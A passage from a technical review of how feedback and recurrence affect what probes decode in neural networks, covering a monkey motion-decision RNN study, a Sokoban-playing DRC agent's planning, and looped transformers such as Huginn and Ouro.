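Here feedback can activate a unit that receives nothing from below. The rest of the architecture and the training were the same.

Probes gave a similar pattern in this network, with the properties becoming easier to decode over time, but the clutter did not fade in the same way. No property mattered in the feedback to the input, since swapping that feedback did no more harm than the control. In the other layers, the properties mattered in much the same way as in the multiplying network.

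This is probably the study's most important result for anyone relying on probes. The two versions have similar probe scores, but only the multiplying network appears to use the location it sends back to the input. The additive network may just leave a trace of the location among the pixels, much as the copying network does in its third unit. The evidence for this is the absence of an effect, and a control that was too disruptive could have hidden a weak one. However, the clutter in the pictures supports the same conclusion, and that evidence doesn't depend on the control.

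Multiplication is not always the better design, since it did worse than addition in Yan and colleagues' larger classifier. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* compares purely multiplicative feedback with feedback that both multiplies and adds, in networks that classify images and sounds. Including the additive effect improved accuracy on several tasks. It brought a network with connections modelled on the human brain to about the level of a network with only feedforward and lateral connections. The two networks differed when the picture and the sound were both inconclusive or in conflict. The brain-like network consistently favoured the picture, while the other network's preference varied with the task and its random starting weights. Like the two versions of the smaller classifier, these networks reached similar scores in different ways.

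### Later experiments on use and selectivity

Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, adapted the swap to pictures in which one object hides between half and three quarters of another. Their network classifies the front object at the first step and the hidden one at the second. Between the two steps, the researchers replaced the network's internal state with the state from a picture that had the same hidden object but a different front object, or the same kind of front object at a different angle. The network then misidentified the hidden object more often, especially when they replaced the state of lower layers. A corresponding swap had little effect on recognition of the front object, which was fully visible, whereas general disruption would probably have harmed recognition of both objects.

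The network in this experiment has recurrent connections only within its layers, so the result concerns activity carried over from one step to the next rather than top-down feedback. Kang and colleagues also built feedforward networks that identify the front object at an intermediate layer and the hidden one at a later layer. These recognised the hidden object better than networks that identified the two in the opposite order. A network can therefore use one object to help recognise another without feedback, and finding that a recurrent network does this doesn't show that it needed feedback to do so.

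*Modulatory feedback determines attentional object segmentation* (Papale, Williford and colleagues, 2025) compares early layers with and without feedback more closely. In its model of the visual cortex, each early area has two matching sets of units. Units in the first set receive only feedforward signals. Each unit in the second set multiplies its partner's activity by a signal from higher areas. The researchers trained the feedforward weights first and froze them before training the feedback, so the feedback could not change them as it did in Yan and colleagues' classifier.

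In the model's versions of V2 and V4, two areas downstream of V1, units with feedback were more selective for object shape than their counterparts without it. Papale and colleagues attribute this to information about object identity arriving from higher areas. They suggest this may help explain why researchers can decode object categories from early visual areas in primates. They measured the units' selectivity rather than a probe's accuracy, but the comparison is close to one with feedback on and off.

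The model also has a variable that feedback can supply but not clarify, which is the object the network is told to attend to. Each picture contains up to three objects, and an instruction at the top of the network selects one. If the instruction is chosen independently of the picture, the pixels don't indicate which object it selects, so the choice can reach an early area only through feedback. A probe that could read the choice from that area would then be reading a fed-back signal.

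## A motion-decision network with its feedback cut, shuffled and left out

In *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making*, Wu and Zhou (eLife, 2025) used small recurrent networks that judge the direction of moving dots. On this single task, they compared cutting the feedback connections with retraining the networks without them, and they also tried scrambling the feedback weights. The networks imitate an experiment on monkeys in which an upcoming eye movement seemed to alter how neurons responded to the dots.

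### The task and the recordings

Two monkeys watched a patch of moving dots and reported the dots' direction by looking at a red or a green target. On each trial, the two targets appeared on opposite sides of the screen's centre, 400 milliseconds before the dots. The monkey had to look at the red target if the dots drifted towards 315° and at the green one if they drifted towards 135°. The targets swapped places at random between trials, so the direction of the dots alone did not predict the direction of the eye movement.

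Coherence is the share of dots that move together. It ranged from zero to 36% for one monkey and from zero to 50% for the other. At zero coherence there was no right answer, and the experimenters rewarded red or green at random.

Wu and Zhou recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the cortex whose neurons respond to visual stimuli and help plan eye movements. Each neuron has a response field, the part of the visual scene that affects its firing. The researchers placed the dots inside this field and aimed to keep both targets outside it. Of 194 neurons that responded to the dots, 104 distinguished the two directions of motion. The main analysis used the 83 of these that were recorded with the targets arranged more horizontally than vertically. Each hemisphere mainly controls eye movements towards the opposite side, so the researchers could compare trials with a contralateral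 target (on the side opposite the recorded hemisphere) and trials with an ipsilateral target (on the same side).

The researchers measured motion selectivity, which is how well an ideal observer could tell the dots' direction from one neuron's firing. It uses the same scale as choice probability, where 0.5 is chance. Selectivity was higher on contralateral trials at every coherence, although the dots were the same and in the same place. In 48 of the 83 neurons, firing on contralateral trials was higher for the preferred direction and lower for the other. They found no significant difference in the 21 neurons they recorded with the targets nearly above and below the centre.

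Contralateral and ipsilateral trials differed more in how firing related to the monkeys' choices than in how it related to the dots. When the researchers held the stimulus fixed statistically, firing was more strongly related to the choice on contralateral trials (p ≈ 10⁻⁶). When they held the choice fixed, firing was related to the stimulus about equally on both sides (p = 0.76). At the lowest coherence above zero, where the monkeys were right on 74% and 67% of trials, the neurons' selectivity reversed on contralateral errors, so it followed the choice. It did not reverse significantly on ipsilateral errors.

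### An eye movement or the colour of a target

A made-up neuron shows what such a result could mean. Suppose it prefers motion towards 315°, the direction that goes with red, and fires as follows, in spikes per second:

| | Chooses 315° (red) | Chooses 135° (green) | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks to the contralateral side | 22 | 8 | 14 | 15 |
| Looks to the ipsilateral side | 18 | 12 | 6 | 15 |

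Wu and Zhou summarise each neuron with a modulation index, the difference between the two gaps divided by their sum. Here it is (14 − 6) / (14 + 6) = 0.4. The neuron's average firing is the same for both eye movements, and only the gap between its responses to the two directions differs, so a linear probe on this neuron alone could not predict where the monkey will look.

The same four numbers also fit an explanation that does not involve the eye movement. The red target is on the contralateral side both when the monkey chooses red and looks to the contralateral side and when it chooses green and looks to the ipsilateral side. In these two cases, the neuron fires 2 spikes above its usual rate of 20 or 10. In the other two, where the contralateral target is green, it fires 2 below. The neuron could be adding a small response to the colour of the contralateral target to its response to the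 motion.

No way of sorting the trials can separate the two explanations, because the chosen colour and the side of the eye movement together always reveal where the red target was, even on errors. Timing is more useful, since the colours appear before the dots. Wu and Zhou found that contralateral and ipsilateral trials already differed before the dots appeared, as we would expect from a response to the colours. They suggest instead that the monkeys were already inclined towards one answer. They told the journal's reviewers that the early signal was most prominent at low and zero coherence. This favours their explanation, because the colours should have had about the same effect at every coherence, though both explanations may be partly right.

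### The reviewers' objections

eLife's editors called the study "valuable" but rated its physiological evidence "incomplete", the journal's term for evidence that only partially supports the main claims. They wanted a map of the same neurons' activity during eye movements and a better account of how the positions of the dots and targets affected the results.

The reviewers were mainly concerned that response fields in LIP can be large. The contralateral target might have touched the edge of a neuron's field, or the neuron might have responded to the plan to look at the target, without any feedback onto its response to motion. Wu and Zhou acknowledged that they had not mapped the fields with a task that involved only eye movements. They had mapped them with a task in which monkeys look at a remembered location, using activity from when the location was on screen and when the monkey was remembering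 it. This method could clearly locate a field for fewer than half of the neurons.

They gave two reasons why selectivity for eye movements was unlikely to explain the result. A general boost from the eye movement should raise firing for both directions of motion, but firing rose for the preferred direction and tended to fall for the other. Average firing before the eye movement was also about the same for both sides. The final version also compared firing in the remembered-location task for the two locations closest to the main task's targets. Firing was slightly but not significantly higher for the ipsilateral location (p = 0.053), whereas an overlap with the contralateral target would predict the opposite.

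This is reasonable evidence against a simple response to the eye movement or to any target on the contralateral side. It does not rule out a response to the target's colour at the edge of the field. Such a response would raise firing for one direction and lower it for the other, leaving the average unchanged, as in the made-up neuron. After the revision, one reviewer was still concerned about the size and location of the response fields.

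Another reviewer objected to the use of "feedback" for the effect in the results section, because recordings from LIP alone cannot show where a signal comes from. Wu and Zhou reworded two headings and changed the abstract to say that feedback connections "might mediate" the effect in the model, rather than that they "mediated" it.

### Fifty networks with motion and target modules

The researchers could control which connections exist in their artificial networks. Each network has 200 recurrent units, split into two halves that stand for the two hemispheres. Each half contains a motion module of 50 units, which receives the direction of the dots, and a target module of 50 units, which receives the colour of one target. Only the target modules connect to the two outputs ("look left" and "look right"), and each half mainly drives the output for the opposite side.

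The motion and target modules in the same half connect in both directions. Between halves, motion modules connect only with motion modules, and target modules only with target modules. The target modules are therefore downstream of the motion modules, and information about the colours or the choice of eye movement can reach a motion module only through the feedback connections.

One reviewer pointed out that the target module need not stand for a separate brain area, since different neurons within LIP could serve the two roles. If so, the model's feedback between modules would correspond to a lateral connection within one brain area.

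Wu and Zhou trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, using dots at 60% and 90% coherence. All 50 exceeded 99% accuracy at these levels. Wu and Zhou then tested them at four new levels: 75%, 55%, 35% and zero.

The motion modules developed much the same pattern as the LIP neurons. In most networks, motion selectivity was higher on contralateral trials at all four levels, with units more active for their preferred direction and less active for the other. Activity related to the network's choice changed much more between the two sides than activity related to the stimulus.

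### Reading feedback from the weights

The feedback weights may explain this pattern. Wu and Zhou sorted the units in each motion module by preferred direction and those in each target module by preferred colour. They counted two units as matched if the task's rule paired their preferred direction and colour, such as 315° and red. On average, feedback connections were excitatory between matched units and inhibitory between unmatched ones.

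Across individual pairs of units, the correlation between feedback strength and how closely the two units' preferences matched averaged 0.11. This was very unlikely to be chance, since most of the 50 networks had a positive correlation. But a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation, so the preferences of two units are a poor guide to the strength of the connection between them.

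The way the researchers measured preferences may also have strengthened the correlation. They calculated a motion unit's preference from its activity after the dots appeared, apparently with feedback running. Suppose a motion unit has no preference of its own but receives excitation from units that prefer red. Those units are more active when the network chooses red, which it usually does when the dots move towards 315°. The motion unit would then appear to prefer 315° because of this feedback. Remeasuring the preferences with feedback cut would show how much this matters.

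We cannot tell from the weights whether the feedback carries the choice of eye movement or just the colour of a target. A red target on the contralateral side can activate red-preferring units in the target module, which then excite the motion units that prefer 315° and inhibit the others. This would produce the made-up neuron's pattern before the network has chosen anything. Once the network has settled on red, the same connections can also send back that choice. Of these two signals, the target module computes only the choice, because the colour is already in its input.

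### Cutting, shuffling and retraining

Wu and Zhou removed or altered the feedback in three ways. They cut it in the trained networks. They also randomly shuffled the weights from the target modules to the motion modules, 100 times for each network, which changed the pattern of the connections but not their total strength. Finally, they trained 50 new networks without feedback.

Networks without feedback also have fewer connections to train, which could itself make them less accurate. The researchers therefore trained another 50 networks without feedback but with more connections elsewhere. These had 8,184 connections on average, compared with 8,193 in the original networks.

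The table gives the statistical results. The F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them. A large F means a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show how large the difference is in percentage points.

| Networks | Difference in motion selectivity between contralateral and ipsilateral trials | Accuracy compared with the original networks |
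|---|---|---|
| Original | Clear (F = 660.8, p ≈ 10⁻⁷⁷) | |
| Feedback cut | Not significant (F = 2.2, p = 0.14) | Lower at all levels above zero coherence (F = 704.7) |
| Feedback shuffled | Much smaller than in the original networks (F = 51.5, p ≈ 10⁻¹¹) | Lower at all levels above zero coherence (F = 883.6) |
| Trained without feedback | Not significant (F = 0.2, p = 0.63) | Lower at all levels above zero coherence (F = 65.6) |
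| Trained without feedback, connections matched | | Lower at 75% and 55% coherence (F = 20.6) |

Cutting the feedback removed the difference between the two sides but did not lower the average motion selectivity of the motion modules. These modules therefore held one signal for the direction of the dots, which came from their own input and remained after the cut, and another that varied with the eye movement, which came from the target modules. Similarly, the made-up neuron without its response to the target's colour fires 20 spikes for one direction and 10 for the other, whichever way the monkey looks. This gap of 10 is the average of the earlier gaps of 14 and 6. An analyst who measured only average selectivity would not have detected the feedback.

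The loss of the difference between the sides follows from the wiring, so it is less informative than it may seem. After the cut, nothing that depends on the colours reaches the motion modules. For a given direction of motion, the colours determine at random which side is correct, so activity in the motion modules must be the same for both sides, apart from chance differences. The same is true of the networks trained without feedback. The researchers could have predicted both results from the design, but not the effects on average selectivity or accuracy.

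After shuffling, the target modules still send their activity back to the motion modules through the rearranged weights. The signal no longer matches each unit's preferred direction, so it raises selectivity in some units and lowers it in others. The researchers' measure averages over units and would miss much of this. A new probe on the whole motion module might still decode the colours or the eye movement. Shuffling therefore tests whether the pattern of the feedback matters, but does not reliably remove the information the feedback carries.

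### Whether the networks needed the feedback

Cutting the feedback in Wu and Zhou's trained networks reduced accuracy at every coherence level above zero, which shows that the networks depended on it. Responses were also slower at 75% and 55% coherence, and they no longer became faster as coherence rose. In the copying network worked by hand, cutting the feedback left every answer correct because nothing used the copy in the upstream module.

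Some of this damage could come from disturbing networks whose weights had adapted to a certain amount of feedback. To check, the researchers separated the feedback connections that fit the rule of the task (excitatory between matched units or inhibitory between unmatched ones) from the rest. The two groups were similar in number and strength, but cutting the connections that fit the rule harmed accuracy much more, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain all the damage.

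The task does not require feedback. All 50 networks trained without it exceeded 99% accuracy at the coherence levels used in training, and their motion modules were selective for motion. They were less accurate than the original networks only at new coherence levels. Matching the number of connections did not remove this gap at 75% and 55% coherence, so the advantage of feedback did not come only from more weights to train.

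Accuracy after the cut therefore shows how far a particular trained network relies on its feedback, while retraining shows how well networks can learn the task without any. Judging by the F values, cutting did considerably more damage here. Someone who had only cut the feedback might have concluded that the task was impossible without it, but with only the retrained networks, they might have underestimated how much the original networks relied on it.

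Wu and Zhou also examined how feedback might help. They reduced the activity of the target modules to a position on a line, with one eye movement at each end, and estimated how strongly the network pulled this position towards either end. The result resembles a landscape with two valleys, where deeper valleys make it harder for noise to carry the network from one choice to the other. Cutting the feedback made the valleys shallower and brought them closer together. The valleys were shallower after cutting only the connections that fit the rule than after cutting only the others.

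The researchers conclude that feedback makes choices more reliable by deepening the valleys. The weights make this plausible, because the connections from the motion modules to the target modules are also stronger between matched units, so units for 315° and units for red can excite each other in a loop. But cutting the feedback changed both the valleys and the accuracy, so it does not show that the shallower valleys caused the errors.

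### Weaker feedback in a three-layer network

A network can perform badly after a change to its feedback even though its modules still hold the information it needs. Kular, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback promotes efficient-coding while attenuating bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks with three recurrent layers of 200 units each and connections in both directions between neighbouring layers. On each trial, the network received one of six stimuli and had to activate the matching output. For 20 networks, one stimulus appeared on 70% of training trials and each of the others on 6%. For another 20, all six appeared equally often.

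After training, the researchers reduced the feedback to 70% of its normal strength and decoded the stimulus from each layer. Decoding accuracy fell but remained at about 82%, compared with 17% for guessing. The networks' own accuracy fell much further. When the researchers weakened only the feedback from the third layer to the second, the networks' accuracy dropped to chance in those with a frequent stimulus and below chance in the others. The layers still encoded which stimulus was shown, but the networks could no longer turn that information into the right output.

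Weakening the feedback also widened the gap in decoding between the frequent stimulus and the rare ones. Kular and colleagues infer that the feedback had learned to protect the decoding of the rare stimuli. Their probes do not test where a late variable originates, because stimulus identity enters at the first layer and can reach every layer without feedback.

Kular and colleagues also built a version of the network that could have tested this. In that version, only the third layer receives a cue indicating which of two rules links the stimuli to the outputs. Information about the cue can reach the first two layers only through feedback, so decoding the cue there before and after cutting the feedback would test this directly, but the researchers decoded only the stimulus.

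Their results also suggest that a fall in accuracy after a cut does not by itself show that the feedback carried information the network otherwise lacked. If weakening feedback by less than a third can reduce a network to guessing while its layers still hold information about the stimulus, the feedback may only have kept activity in the range the output weights were trained on. Wu and Zhou's comparison of two similar groups of connections is better evidence that the content of the feedback matters, because cutting either group removes a similar amount of feedback.

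## A game-playing network whose last layer feeds its first

In Wu and Zhou's networks, information about the target colours could reach a motion module only through feedback. The source of information is harder to identify in the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, because all of its layers receive the board. Probes can decode the agent's plan from every layer, and the last layer sends its output back to the first. The first layer may therefore compute the plan itself, copy it from the last layer, or do some of both.

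In the game Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid of walls and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play the game by reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for getting boxes onto targets. They gave it no search procedure and no model of the game's rules, but it still solved 99% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

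### Three layers and three ticks per move

The usual version, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and runs all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The layers are ConvLSTMs, whose memory is a grid matching the board. For every square, a layer keeps 32 numbers in its memory and 32 in its output, and it updates them with small filters that cover the square and its immediate neighbours.

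At each tick, a layer combines the board, its own state from the previous tick, and the current output of the layer before it. Layer 1 has no layer before it, so it receives the output of the last layer from the previous tick:

input to layer 1 at tick n = output of layer 3 at tick n − 1

Each layer also gets a summary of its own previous output across the whole grid, which lets information travel faster than the small filters allow. Unrolled, the main path is

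layer 1, tick 1 → layer 2, tick 1 → layer 3, tick 1 → layer 1, tick 2 → …

and it passes through nine layers for every move. The state carries over between moves, so layer 1 lacks feedback only at the very first tick of a level. After that, it can hold anything that layer 3 had computed by the previous tick.

### What the probes predict

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) with the same last-to-first connection. They probed it for the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square and the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square. Either variable can also take the value "never". Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after the level had ended. Drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' predictions usually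 form connected routes from boxes to targets.

The researchers trained separate linear probes for each layer, using the layer's memory after the third tick of each move. Some probes received the numbers for a single square, and others also received those for the eight squares around it. As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board.

Most squares are labeled "never", so a probe could be highly accurate without finding any plan. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of a class and raises few false alarms. The table shows the average of the F1 scores they list for the five classes, where 1 is a perfect score.

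| Variable and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushes, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes, 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Agent's steps, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's steps, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

Probes score low on the raw board, so they are unlikely to be computing the plan themselves. But they would also score above this baseline if they were decoding a plan copied from layer 3.

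To follow the plan over time, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five moves of 1,000 levels, giving it 15 ticks to compute. The scores rose in all three layers over those ticks. The extra time also helped the agent play. In levels where it had to avoid blocking a corridor, it solved at least half of those with a two-square corridor without extra time, but had to be held still for three moves to solve at least half of those with a 14-square corridor. We would expect this if the plan grows a few squares at a time.

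Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, probed another DRC(3,3) and also found that the plan became longer and more accurate with more computation. Their probe for box directions had an F1 of 0.86. However, it received the joined states of all three layers, so its score does not measure how the layers differ. They also left out the first five moves of each level because the plan was still forming, which is when a delay between layers would be easiest to see.

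### Whether every layer plans

Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent refines its plan from layer to layer, since the scores are similar across layers. This is plausible, but the scores would look much the same if layer 1 only held a copy of layer 3's plan. The probes read layer 1 at the third tick, after it has received two outputs that layer 3 computed during the same move, as well as those from earlier moves. The rise in scores over the 15 ticks doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because a copy would improve one tick after the original did.

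Bush and colleagues also trained an agent with a single layer that ran for nine ticks per move. The probes found a plan in that layer, which had no other layer to get it from, and the agent solved 84.9% of new levels. A single layer can therefore plan by itself if it runs for long enough. This doesn't show that layer 1 of the three-layer agent does so, since training may have divided the work differently there.

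They also trained an agent with nine layers and one tick per move. The probes could reliably decode box plans only in layers 6 to 8, and plans for the agent's own steps only in layers 8 and 9. Layer 9 feeds layer 1, but the plans for the agent's steps were not reliably decodable there, so the connection doesn't automatically make everything in the last layer decodable in the first.

A third agent had 24 blocks of layers and no recurrence. Its scores for box pushes rose until about layer 10, and its scores for the agent's steps rose until about layer 16. So a network can build a plan in stages without feedback, and the stages are then visible in the scores. In DRC(3,3), the repeated ticks could hide a similar division between layers.

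### Changing the plan in one layer

Bush and colleagues next tested whether the agent uses the plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To change the plan, they added a probe's weights for "never" to a layer's memory at squares along the short route, and the probe's weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

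| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe weights | Agent's own route: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results suggest that the plan in layer 1 influences behaviour, unlike the unused copy in the copying network. But like the swaps in Thorat and colleagues' classifier, they don't show where the plan originated.

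A further experiment gives better evidence that the layers do different jobs. It used levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter later. Without extra time to compute, the agent failed all of them. The researchers tried to help it by writing into a layer either that the agent would step into the corridor or that the box would go elsewhere. In layer 2, writing the agent's step worked very well, but writing the box's direction worked no better than adding random vectors. In layer 3, writing the box's direction worked better than writing the agent's step. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3. Layer 2 has the highest probe score for box pushes, so a high score doesn't guarantee that changing the variable there will change what the agent does.

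The nine-layer agent had a similar mismatch. Changing the box's route worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probe was somewhat more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues think the agent may represent its box plans in several layers but revise them in only one.

In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the joined state of all three layers, using hard levels instead of specially designed ones. Changing the predicted box direction altered the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they counted success with any alternative direction that didn't obviously get the box stuck. This is good evidence that the agent uses the plan, but the effect can't be assigned to a single layer.

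The two groups also disagree about whether the agent evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues see signs that it does, because it drops routes that turn out to be impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it compares the value of several plans before choosing one, though they have low confidence in this result. If planning requires such a comparison, even a layer that builds routes by itself might not count as planning.

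### Where the network extends its plans

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the weights of a DRC(3,3) to find out how it builds a plan. Many of the network's 96 output channels represent movement directly, so they did not need probes. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will go right. They identified 59 of these path channels. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the number, still reduced it by 41.3%. Erasing a channel removes its stored plan whether the plan came from the layer's own memory or from feedback, so this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

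The weights show that filters reading the board activate path channels in the first layer at squares near boxes, targets and the agent, so this layer has the beginnings of a route without any feedback. Other filters, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then lengthen the route. If "box right" is active at one square, a kernel also activates it at the next square to the right. Some kernels extend routes forwards from boxes, others extend them backwards from targets, and a weaker set extends them around corners. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels can carry back along a route to erase it. When the researchers multiplied the strength of the extension kernels by 1.4, the agent could then solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

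Taufeeque and colleagues found extension kernels both in the weights a layer applies to its own earlier output and in those it applies to the output of the layer before it. For layer 1, that preceding layer is layer 3 at the previous tick. If the weights on that connection include extension kernels too, the feedback extends plans as well as copying them. Suppose layer 3 holds a route of four squares, and the kernel adds a fifth as the signal enters layer 1. Four squares then came from downstream and the fifth originated in layer 1, so the route as a whole has no single origin.

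Layer 1 has weights for starting a route and very likely for extending one, which is the strongest evidence that it does some planning of its own. But these weights only show what the connections can do, not how much of the plan in layer 1 would remain without layer 3.

### Cutting the connection and probing again

Guez and colleagues trained agents without the last-to-first connection. These agents' results varied more between training runs, and their final performance was slightly lower. The task therefore doesn't require the connection, but an agent trained with it may still depend on it, as Wu and Zhou's networks did. Guez and colleagues did not probe the agents trained without the connection. Nobody appears to have published the more direct test of cutting the connection in a trained agent and probing layer 1 again.

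DRC(3,3) suits this test well. When the connection from the last layer to the first is cut, layer 1 receives only the board and its own earlier state, so it must have computed any plan it contains. The experimenter should hold the agent still for the first 15 ticks of a level, as Bush and colleagues did, so that its moves can't carry information back to layer 1 through the board. Training a new probe for each layer and tick would allow for changes in how the layers encode the plan.

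The labels come from the agent's later moves, which may change when the feedback connection is cut. One solution is to take the labels from the intact agent's play and use levels with only one workable route for each box. If there were several routes, layer 1 could form a different but equally good plan and get a low score for it. Cutting the connection might also push layer 1's activity outside its normal range. Repeating the test with the feedback fixed at its average value instead of zero would help check for this.

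Swapping the feedback would add a second test. The experimenter could run the agent on two copies of a board, one of which has an extra wall blocking a box's short route. Layer 1 would see the open board but receive layer 3's output from the blocked one. Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern:

| Hypothesis | Layer 1 after the cut | Layer 1 with feedback from the blocked board |
|---|---|---|
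| Layer 1 only holds a copy | Score stays where it was at the first tick | Shows the long route |
| Layer 1 plans alone | Score rises as before | Shows the short route |
| All layers extend a shared plan | Score rises more slowly, especially for long routes | Shows parts of both routes |
| Later layers correct layer 1's plans | Score rises, but routes that the intact agent would drop remain | Loses the short route, although it is open |

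The slower rise follows from how the kernels work. Suppose a route has a gap of 12 squares and each pass through a layer adds one square at both ends, so that the gap closes after six passes. The intact network makes three passes per tick, one in each layer, and needs two ticks. Layer 1 alone makes one pass per tick and needs six. The result of probing layer 1 alone therefore depends on the tick. The route would still be missing at the third tick, which could suggest that layer 1 had only held a copy. By the fifteenth it would be complete, and feedback would seem to have made no difference.

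Given the circuit analysis, a slower rise seems most likely, perhaps with some uncorrected routes. A pure copy would be surprising because the first layer has its own filters for starting routes from the board.

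## Language models that feed late states or outputs back in

Looped transformers are language models that, like the Sokoban agent, send the output of their last layer back to their first. They run the same block of layers several times before producing each word. Ordinary language models have no such connection, but every word they produce becomes part of their next input. In both kinds of model, a probe on an early layer may decode something that later layers computed.

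A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for each token. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to gather information from the states of earlier tokens, then adds its result to the current token's state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds to the state instead of replacing it, most of the information that enters a layer also comes out of it.

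### One layer at four depths

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, describe looping with a short equation:

h(r + 1) = f(h(r))

Here h(r) is the set of token states after r passes, and f is the whole block of layers, which uses the same weights on every pass. A block of four layers run four times has an effective depth of 16, and its layer 1 runs at depths 1, 5, 9 and 13.

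Suppose such a model has to answer "Who is Ann's boss's boss's boss?" Ann's boss is Ben, Ben's boss is Cara, and Cara's boss is Dev. In each pass, layer 3 looks up the boss of the last person found, until it reaches Dev. The table shows the latest person a probe could decode after each layer, with the depth in brackets.

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Ann (1) | Ben (5) | Cara (9) | Dev (13) |
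| Layer 2 | Ann (2) | Ben (6) | Cara (10) | Dev (14) |
| Layer 3 | Ben (3) | Cara (7) | Dev (11) | Dev (15) |
| Layer 4 | Ben (4) | Cara (8) | Dev (12) | Dev (16) |

An analyst who probes layer 1 during the last pass will find Dev there and may report that layer 1 encodes the answer. Layer 1 encodes it only at depth 13, and does not look anyone up at any depth. Layer 3 looks up Dev at pass 3, but it also looks up Ben and Cara at other passes, so a location in a looped transformer must include both a layer and a pass. An experimenter who disables layer 3 in every pass disables it at four depths.

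Trained models can develop a similar pattern. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained a four-layer block that runs eight times. Each prompt listed the links of a ring of 16 numbered nodes in shuffled order and asked which node lies a given number of steps from a starting node. They trained a separate linear probe for every layer of every pass. On four-step walks, the nodes became decodable one after another, and the answer appeared by depth 16. On longer walks, the probes could still decode a node for about two passes after the walk had moved past it, although the model's output step no longer produced it.

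The number of steps per pass varied with the design. A two-layer block run 16 times usually advanced about one step per pass, while an eight-layer block run four times advanced several. So we can't directly compare the pass at which a variable appears across models.

The weights are the same in every pass, so any difference between passes must come from what enters the layers. Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, used this fact to study two sizes of Ouro, a family of language models that run their whole stack of layers four times. They gave the models lists of who had which box and what each box contained, then asked questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?" In attention, a token's query is compared with other tokens' keys to determine which tokens it gets information from, and those tokens' values determine what information it gets.

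Mu and Wang took questions that the model got wrong after pass 1 and right after pass 3. They copied the final token's queries from pass 3 into the same layers during pass 1, which corrected 90% of the errors in the smaller model and 97% in the larger one. Queries from a different question corrected only 24% and 21%, about as many as guessing among the four colours would. So the layers could already do the lookup in pass 1 if they had the right queries.

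The researchers also copied queries from a question in which the same person had a different box. The model most often gave the colour that this other box had in the current list (45% and 48% of cases), and much less often the other question's answer (13% and 8%). The late queries therefore seem to carry information more about which box to look in than about the colour, although about a third of the larger model's answers followed the position of a line in the list. As Mu and Wang point out, this doesn't show where the model computes which box to look in.

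### Readability in Huginn depends on the decoder

Huginn is a looped language model. Two layers process the prompt once, a block of four layers then runs many times, and two final layers, called the coda, prepare the output. At every pass, the block receives the output of the first two layers and the state from the previous pass.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran Huginn for 16 passes, an effective depth of 68, and decoded its state after every layer with two decoders that needed no training. The logit lens applies the model's output step to an intermediate state as if it were the final one. The coda lens first runs the state through the two coda layers.

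On 100 arithmetic questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", the decoded tokens changed abruptly between layers within each pass. With the logit lens, many of the top five tokens from the block's first three layers were numbers, but almost none from the fourth layer were. With the coda lens, nearly all the top five tokens from the fourth layer were numbers, but almost none from the first two were. In one example, the logit lens decoded the fourth layer's state as words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens decoded it as digits.

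Results from the coda lens suggest that information about the numbers remains in the state in a different form at the end of each pass, so the next pass could use it without computing the numbers again. The logit lens alone could suggest that every pass recomputes them, because the numbers disappear from its readout at the end of each pass and return at the start of the next. Lu and colleagues propose that the fourth layer's output has an unusual form because it must work as input to both the next pass and the coda.

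The coda lens consists of two full transformer layers, so it may do part of the arithmetic itself, like the nonlinear probe in the copying network. A linear probe trained separately for each layer and pass would better test whether the numbers are present throughout.

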